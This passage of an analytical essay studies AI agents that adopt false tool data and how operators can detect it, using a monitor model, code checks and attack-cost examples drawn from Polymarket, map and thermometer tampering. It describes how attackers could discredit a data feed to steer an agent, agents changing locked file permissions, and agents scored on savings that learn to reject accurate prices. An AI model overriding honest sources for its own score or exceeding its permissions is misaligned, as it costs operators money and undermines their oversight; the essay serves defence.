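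Agents that retried a failing call at most once also gave wrong answers more often than those that retried three times or more. This doesn't show that retrying prevents mistakes, because agents retry when they can see that something failed, and truncated data looks like a successful result.

### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest remedy is to give the agent an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. Under "Compare", the agent had to check a tool's result against its existing knowledge and the requirements of the task. Under "Verify", it had to make one further check of a different kind if it found a conflict. Under "Disclose", it had to state any competing claims and explain its choice. For each instruction, they measured how often the agent adopted false data and how accurate it was when the data was correct.

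| Instruction | Search: accuracy with correct data | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct data | Sub-agent: adoption | Code executor: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Adoption of false data fell the most for search and summaries when agents were told to compare, but this instruction also made them reject correct data. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points when search results were correct. The benefit for search is smaller than the table suggests, because agents did not receive false results on the same questions each time. On matched questions, adoption fell by 5.3 points. If a wrong answer is equally harmful whether the data is false or correct, the instruction does more good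 than harm only when the probability of false data is above 3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3), or 38%, and few operators would keep a source that is wrong that often.

Nearly all of the accuracy lost in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while each of the other five models changed by less than one point. Under this instruction, Qwen3-30B also received the planted falsehood on only about half of the questions, down from 90%, so it had apparently searched much less and relied on its memory. With the sub-agent, five of the six models became less accurate. Operators should therefore test the instruction with correct data on the model they plan to use.

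Telling agents to verify offered the better tradeoff, with little or no loss of accuracy. It worked best with the code executor, where an agent can derive the result another way. With that tool, the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano adopted the false answer fell from 60% to 31%. The instruction helped less with search, where repeated queries returned the same false information. The adoption rate is a poor measure of how well the instruction to disclose works, since an agent can report a conflict and still choose the false answer.

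Other experiments found similarly modest gains. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, warning agents that their tools might be unreliable raised scores by 1 to 6 points. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, with almost no loss of correct ones. The instruction didn't help when the data was truncated, because an agent that mistakes partial data for complete data has no reason to treat its answer as invented.

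Letting the model reason before it acts helps too. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that step, the agents gave right answers just as often, but false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs.

### Labels, training and internal signals

A tool's provider could attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues added such labels to false search results and told six models to take them into account. The label "Low" reduced adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, and "High" left it at 74.9%. Adoption was only slightly lower with a reliability score of 0.10 (71.5%) than with 0.95 (73.7%). Attributing the results to Reuters or to Reddit made almost no difference. When the models weren't told to consider the labels, the labels had no clear effect. Even if labels had a larger effect, someone would still need to know which results to label as unreliable.

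Further training did little better. Yang and colleagues trained three models on examples of successful answers, on pairs of answers in which the better one resisted false data, and with rewards for correct answers. Training on pairs produced the largest drop in adoption without a serious loss of accuracy. It cut Qwen3-30B's adoption rate by 4.7 points and its accuracy with correct data by 1.7 points. But training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of an agent resisting false results raised its adoption rate from 69% to 79% and lowered its accuracy with correct data from 94.5% to 85.6%. Some methods used only a few hundred examples, and the examples came from a different model, so these experiments don't show what a developer could achieve with a large training effort.

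Another approach uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations from just after the code executor replied. It distinguished correct results from false ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the agent accepted both. They then shifted the activations in the direction associated with false results. A mild shift cut Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45%, and accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. The strongest shift cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell to 10%. The other two models improved less. This method requires access to a model's internal workings, so operators can't use it with models available only through a company's online service.

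The classifier might be more useful as an alarm, because it would not change the model's behaviour. But its accuracy on calculations is weak evidence that it would work on prices, because a model can work out a logarithm itself but can't work out the price of sunflower oil on a given day.

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that tool evidence did the most harm when the model's own answer was more likely to be right than the tool's. It describes a method, CASE, that protects the model's answer in those cases and lets the tool correct weaker answers. The method follows the same logic as weighting two sensors by their reliability, and it depends on a good estimate of how reliable the model is.

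### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agents. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send advice. A program then checked whether the final answer's main figures appeared in the tools' outputs and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had received. If a check failed, the agent got one chance to revise.

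Right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This took an average of 6.4 model calls per run in addition to the agent's 11 steps. One of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer false answers, but its right answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The checks in code were essential. An early version without them only asked the monitoring model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones, so the false alarms nearly cancelled out the benefit.

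The monitor, like the agents, did worst with truncated data. False answers fell only from 38% to 32%, because no error appeared and in most runs the monitor didn't intervene. The program couldn't help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows matches those rows. A check of this kind would catch an oil-buying agent that invented a price, but if the feed itself showed a false $850, the order would match the feed and pass.

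The monitor's instructions also recommend one or two retries after a timeout and none after a refusal of access. If a file is missing, the agent should list the folder's contents to find the file's real name before trying again. Checking first is even more important for an agent that spends money. If it orders 400 tonnes and never receives a reply, the order may still have gone through, and retrying could bring the total to 800. The agent should look up its open orders first. None of these experiments separately measured the effect of checking before retrying.

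Some agents can repair a fault themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files they could not open, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 10% to 82%. Such repairs carry a different risk outside the experiment, where the locked file was a fault, because in a company somebody may have locked it deliberately.

### Rejecting bad data with no good backup

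Detecting false data helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that ran each search twice and kept the result only if the two copies largely agreed. In their tests, the filter never accepted a false result, but the benefit was small. When 70% of results were false, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 5.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 4.8.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 out of 100 without data from its tool, so it had almost nothing to fall back on when the filter was used. The same effect appears within a single model, Qwen2.5-7B. The filter improved its results by 27 points on questions the model could answer from memory, but made no clear difference on the others.

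The filter also threw away good data, because it discarded both copies of a result whenever one was correct and the other was false. When 30% of results were false, it accepted 51% of all results, close to the 49% chance that both copies were correct.

The filter worked as well as it did because the simulated errors varied from one search to the next. A frozen feed or the altered code executor would pass it. If the oil buyer's only backup is its own memory of prices, it should wait rather than substitute remembered prices.

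### Newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. Kaynar and colleagues published in November 2026 but used two Llama-3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues gave 90 of their search questions to the most recent large models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted roughly half of the false answers, from 49% for Grok 4.6 to 59% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even on questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted 33% to 40% of the false answers. With so few questions, the differences between the four mean little, but the test does show that strong models have this problem too.

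None of these studies includes the stronger models that AI companies have since released, and the trends across earlier models don't clearly predict how the new ones will behave. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, larger models usually adopted less false data, though not with every tool. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks but were worse at stopping. An operator can test its own agent by replaying past prices with false ones added.

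## How the power to override can be exploited

Making agents more suspicious, an obvious remedy when they believe false data from their tools this easily, gives attackers a second way to exploit them. An agent that always follows its source loses money when someone tampers with the source. If the agent may override the source, it can also lose money while the source is working perfectly, because an attacker only has to convince it that the source has failed.

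Schlichtkrull's simulations suggest that it may not be difficult to make an agent distrust an honest source by giving it a false warning. Agents had to decide whether to pass false documents along to their users. GPT-4.1 passed along 90% of them with no help, 45% after reading a refutation of the claim, and 25% after reading a warning about the source. The warning worked better than the refutation for all 19 models tested. Schlichtkrull did not try false warnings about honest sources, but a model that can't check a warning has no obvious way to tell whether it is true. The attacker would need to write a detailed warning, since a one-word label of "Low" reliability hardly changed agents' behavior in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

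### An attack through the backup source

Suppose the manufacturer's agent buys oil only when it sees a price below $900 a tonne. The price is $1,000, so the agent isn't buying. A dishonest seller would make a profit of $40,000 if the agent ordered 400 tonnes, but bribing someone at the publisher to change the feed would cost $100,000, so the seller doesn't try.

The operator then allows the agent to take the price from a small online market if the feed's timestamps are more than ten minutes old. The seller can spend $15,000 to flood the publisher's server with requests, which delays the feed, though the prices it sends are still correct. The seller can spend another $10,000 to push down the price on the small market by selling a few tonnes there at a loss. The agent notices the old timestamps, reads $850 on the small market and orders 400 tonnes, which the supplier invoices at $1,000. After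 spending $25,000, the seller keeps $15,000.

If *C* is the cost of corrupting the designated source, *D* the cost of discrediting it and *B* the cost of corrupting the backup source, then

cost of the cheapest attack = the smaller of *C* and *D* + *B*

The right to substitute makes the agent easier to rob whenever *D* + *B* is less than *C*. In this example, the right does harm unless the backup costs at least $85,000 to corrupt. Backups often cost less than that to corrupt, because the operator chose the best source as the main one and gives less attention to one it seldom uses. Liquity's program, for example, would have accepted its backup feed's newest price before anyone could dispute it.

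Other rules change the costs in different ways.

| The agent's rule | Cheapest way to make it buy at a false price | Cheapest way to stop it buying at a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the feed | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Switch to the backup when the feed fails a check | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Hold when the feed fails a check | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| Buy only when the feed and the backup agree | $110,000 | $10,000 |

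Theft is hardest under the last rule, because the seller would have to corrupt both sources. But this rule is also the easiest to obstruct, because anyone who can shift the price on the small market can make the two sources disagree without touching the feed.

### What a right to hold creates instead

An agent that may only hold when it distrusts its feed never acts on a backup price, so discrediting the feed doesn't lead to a mistaken purchase, but it does stop the agent from buying. Suppose oil really has fallen to $850 and a rival wants the cheap oil for itself. The rival can spend $15,000 to delay the feed, which keeps the manufacturer out of the market and costs the manufacturer up to $60,000 in savings.

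How long the rival can stop the agent for a given sum depends on how the hold ends. If the agent resumes as soon as the feed recovers, and each delay lasts an hour, the rival must pay for eight delays, a total of $120,000, to stop it for an eight-hour day. If only the purchasing manager can release the agent, and the manager has gone home for the weekend, a single delay on Friday evening stops it for the whole weekend.

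Holding is safe from theft unless the agent must keep trading and holds by using the last accepted price, which becomes wrong as soon as the market moves. An attacker can then pay $15,000 to discredit the feed and wait for the market to move, without having to corrupt a backup. Although the attacker can't set the price, they can choose when it freezes. The borrowers who pledged worthless LUNA profited from a frozen price in the same way, although no attacker had frozen it.

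Holds can also wear people down. If an attacker triggers three false alarms a day for a month, the manager will probably start releasing held orders without checking, and the attacker can wait until then to make the real attack.

### A map and a thermometer

Betting markets show what happens when a large payment depends on one source that other people can influence. On Polymarket, a betting site that runs on a blockchain, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Each market's rules describe how to settle it and often name a source.

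In one market, people bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* defined capture by a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. If the map showed any part of a certain road junction in red by the deadline, "Yes" won, even if Russia later lost control.

Shortly before the market settled, someone at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) coloured the junction red on its map, indicating a Russian advance. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that there was little sign of such an advance, that users had put $1.3 million into the market, and that some stood to gain as much as $330 for every dollar. The red area was gone by the next morning. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025),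 the institute called the edit unauthorised and apologised. It then removed a researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. Nobody has shown publicly that this person placed a bet or took money from someone who did. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the junction turned red just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, but the institute dates the edit to the following night.

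Polymarket followed the map and paid the wrong people. Waiting until the next afternoon would have revealed the edit, but "Yes" would still have won under a literal reading of the rules, because the map had shown the junction in red before the deadline. To avoid that result, whoever settled the market would have needed the distinction the English court drew in *Veba Oil* between making a mistake in the agreed job and doing a different job. The bettors had agreed to rely on ISW's assessment, and ISW says the edit was not part of it.

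A right to switch maps would have been riskier. Responsible Statecraft mentions two competing maps, which had disagreed with ISW's map about a railway in another town that October. Honest maps often differ when front lines are uncertain, so a bettor who was about to lose could usually find one that justified a switch.

ISW now puts a note on its map while edits are under way and another when the day's version is final. An agent can avoid acting on a half-finished map by waiting for the second note, though an insider who can change the map may be able to change the note too.

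The other case involved a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, which Polymarket reportedly used to settle bets on the city's highest temperature of the day. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes sudden rises of 4°C on the evening of 6 April and 5°C on 15 April, each setting the day's maximum. According to Euronews (2026), the first rise took twelve minutes, and other sources showed different figures. DL News reported that the French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the airport police of tampering, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as its data.

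That is strong evidence of tampering, but CNN (2026) noted that the exact cause was unconfirmed and the investigation was ongoing. The popular story about a hairdryer began as an online rumour. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the story to the weather service in its headline, but the statement quoted in the article mentions only physical findings and sensor analysis.

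Travel Extra reports winnings of $34,000 over the two days, including $21,000 that one trader made on 15 April. Euronews reports that a single user won almost €30,000 on 6 April alone, but this may be the two-day total, since $34,000 was about €29,000. NPR (2026) reports that one trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

A hold would have worked well here. Thermometers elsewhere in Paris did not show the jump, and the temperature soon fell again, so comparing the reading with neighbouring stations, as weather centres do, would have exposed the false reading within hours. The bets were afterwards moved to a sensor at Paris-Le Bourget airport, but an attacker could tamper with that one too.

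The case also shows how small *D* can be. A bettor who dislikes an accurate thermometer's readings could heat it until it shows an implausible 60°C, wait for the market to disqualify it and switch to its backup, and then heat the backup just enough to win the bet.

### Disputed votes

Polymarket decides many outcomes through a procedure run by a project called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Disputes can go to a vote of UMA's token holders, which takes 48 to 96 hours, and holders with more tokens have more votes.

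The right to object is a power to override the first answer, and people mostly seem to use it sensibly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers proposed too early. They also explain how an attacker could profit from the vote. Once an outcome is clear, shares in the losing side cost almost nothing. Someone could buy a million at two cents each and then push the vote towards the false answer, turning $20,000 into $1 million.

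Liu and colleagues describe a failure from March 2025. Polymarket users had traded about $7 million of bets on whether Ukraine would accept an American mineral deal by the end of the month. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed resolving the market as "Yes". Others challenged the proposal, but token holders voted to uphold it, and holders of "Yes" shares were paid. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats an allegation that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. If so, that person still needed many others to vote the same way. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the outcome had surprised its users but didn't refund them.

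Polymarket had followed its procedure. Waiting until the end of the month would have avoided the error, since the question was still open. Overruling the vote would have helped the losers, but it would also have given every losing side in later disputes a reason to demand the same.

UMA's designers intended an attack on the vote to cost more than it could earn, which is hard to guarantee when the bets grow faster than the value of the tokens. In 2025 a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit reached $242 million in volume, while all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because volume counts the same shares each time they change hands, and the article found no proof of manipulation. But an attacker doesn't use up the tokens by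 voting with them. Liu and colleagues point out that the main penalty is a possible fall in the tokens' price, which has no fixed relation to the attacker's gain and compensates nobody.

Voters may be biased even without planning an attack. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some token holders who ruled on disputes also held bets in the same markets. The Defiant reported from the same investigation that, in most disputes, more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets.

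### Keeping the gains and contesting the losses

A person who can cancel a trade after seeing how it turned out has an advantage even if nobody tampers with anything. A bettor who repeatedly stakes $100 at even odds breaks even on average. If the bettor can void half of the losing bets, they still win $100 half the time but lose $100 only a quarter of the time. That is an average profit of $25 a bet, taken from the people on the other side.

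Some Polymarket traders had almost exactly this power. The site matches orders on its own computers and then sends them to the blockchain for settlement. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (Chen, Long and Su, 2026) explains that a trader could move money out of their account between matching and settlement, so that the settlement failed and the trade disappeared. This cost about two cents on average.

Chen, Long and Su examined 757,580 failed settlements in which the trader had made this kind of change during a market's last minute or after its end. In 94% of them the trader avoided a loss, whereas accidental failures should have cancelled winning and losing bets alike. Traders avoided $61.3 million in losses and missed $0.4 million in gains, a ratio of 161 to 1. Once a market had ended and everyone knew the result, the failures helped the trader at least 98% of the time. Some innocent failures may also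 favor the trader, for instance if people who are losing run out of money, but that can hardly explain so large an imbalance.

Other traders suffered too, because one failed order could make valid orders in the same settlement fail. Polymarket acknowledged the problem in 2026 and announced two urgent upgrades.

Exchanges have long known about this incentive. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation paper from the international body of securities regulators, discusses letting an exchange refuse a cancellation if it has good reason to think someone is trying to "game" the system. It adds that some exchanges may refuse to cancel even genuine errors, so that traders take more care. FINRA's requirement that brokers certify a technical fault serves a similar purpose.

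A filing by PHLX, an options exchange in Philadelphia, published in the Federal Register (2013), shows how to make cancellation less attractive. For the largest errors, the exchange changed the price instead of cancelling the trade, and the new price slightly penalized the party that had made the mistake. A member whose claim failed paid $5,000. PHLX also proposed letting some customers cancel when the new price went beyond their limit, but gave them only 20 minutes to accept the new price, partly so that they couldn't watch the market before deciding.

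The $5,000 charge mainly discourages small claims. A trader who could escape a loss of $100,000 would gain on average from any claim with more than about a 5% chance of success.

After the flash crash, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why Nasdaq and NYSE should only cancel 90 percent of 'erroneous' trades*, objected that the cancellations rewarded careless traders and penalised careful ones. Letting a tenth of these trades stand would, like the excess on an insurance policy, leave traders with part of the loss and so give them a reason to set a minimum price.

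Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss. It affects whoever holds the power to cancel trades, as well as the traders. Heilbron (2024), in *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation*, applies the idea to LME Clear, the London Metal Exchange's guarantor. LME Clear could lose $22.75 million of its own money if member firms defaulted, which gave it a reason to watch them closely. When the exchange cancelled the nickel trades in 2022, that money was safe and the sellers of nickel bore the loss. A guarantor that expects such a rescue has less reason to watch its members.

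Heilbron suggests allowing mass cancellation only in narrower circumstances, or only after the guarantor has lost its own stake. The argument is about incentives, and Heilbron does not measure whether LME Clear became less careful. The power is also unusual, since few guarantors can count on an exchange under the same ownership to void trades for them.

### An agent with results to show

An AI agent may have an incentive to override a data source if its developer or operator scores it on results, even though it has no money of its own at stake. Suppose the manufacturer scores its purchasing agent on how far below the budgeted price of $1,000 a tonne it buys. The feed shows $1,000 and a small market shows $890. The agent records no saving if it accepts the feed, but it can buy at $890 and record a saving of $110 a tonne if it declares the feed faulty.

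An agent can come to reject accurate prices without intending to deceive anyone. Training that rewards savings strengthens whatever judgments preceded them, which may include a readiness to find fault with high prices. Developers have often found models exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but it is much less clear how often agents reject accurate readings for this reason. Most experiments on false tool data reward the agent for a right answer and give it no incentive to prefer a wrong one.

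An operator can look for selective doubt as Chen and colleagues did, by sorting overrides by whom they helped. If the feed is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the agent should question suspiciously low prices about as often as suspiciously high ones. An agent that questions 38 high prices and 2 low ones is worth investigating, but the imbalance doesn't prove selective doubt, because a feed that lags behind a falling market will be too high every time.

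A better way of scoring the agent would help more. The operator could wait for the invoice before crediting any saving, and penalize false alarms and missed faults equally. But there is no invoice for oil the agent didn't buy, so someone has to look up the true price later for the days it held off.

### Limiting the power

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of American economists and lawyers, preferred setting price limits in advance to cancelling trades afterwards. An operator could apply this idea by refusing any backup price more than 5% below the last accepted reading. After a reading of $1,000, the lowest price the agent could substitute would be $950, and the dishonest seller would gain nothing for their $25,000. However, a seller who learns the limit can wait until oil costs $940, when a 5% fall is enough to trigger the order. In *Beating Bad Trades* (2013), the committee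 also accepted that limits can be based on outdated prices and slow the market's response to news. It proposed letting traders waive the limit and accept the consequences. That suits people trading with their own money, but the operator would bear the consequences of an agent's waiver, so only the operator should be able to waive the limit.

The cost-of-attack example supports a stricter standard for switching to a backup than for holding. One failed check could be enough for the agent to hold, while a switch might require a second backup that agrees with the first. If the second costs $80,000 to corrupt, attacking through the backups costs $105,000, and the seller might as well attack the feed. This standard works for a buyer with full tanks, but a lending program in a crash can't wait safely, because its bad debts grow while it is idle. A borrower facing liquidation might pay $15,000 to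 keep it idle.

A reviewer with no stake in the outcome would have helped in the UMA disputes, but such a person also has little reason to study the evidence. Liu and colleagues try to solve this by giving reviewers a stake in being right. Reviewers vote, earn a fee and put up a deposit, which they lose if a second, more trusted body finds they voted wrongly. The deposits needed to control a vote must be worth at least as much as an attacker could gain. If half the votes are enough to win and the possible gain is $1 million, all the deposits together must total at least $2 million.

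In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, the necessary fee was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets the system accepted, assuming moderate checking costs. That fee seems reasonable, but the design still leaves the final decision to a body that everyone has to trust. A small company may have even more trouble finding a neutral reviewer. If the purchasing manager's bonus depends on the cost of oil, the manager is no more neutral than the agent.

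Waiting a day would have exposed both the red junction and the warm thermometer, because neither lasted that long. But the traders with the vanishing orders exploited a delay in which they could see the result before the trade became final, while the other side could do nothing. A waiting period is therefore safest when nobody can use it to back out. For the oil buyer, that means recording why it doubts a reading before it learns what the price did next, and letting the order go ahead automatically if the check clears the reading.

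Records make it possible to enforce the other safeguards. IOSCO recommends that market supervisors look for repeated patterns of error trades, which can indicate manipulation or faulty systems. An agent's log should include both the readings it accepted and those it rejected, since selective doubt can be detected only by comparing them. Notifying the operator promptly matters most when the agent switches sources, because a person may still be able to stop the order. But an attacker can hide an important notice among many trivial ones, so the operator may want a phone call when the agent switches sources and a daily summary of brief holds.

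Someone also has to read the log. The blockchain publicly recorded every failed Polymarket settlement, yet the failures that Chen, Long and Su analysed continued for nine months.
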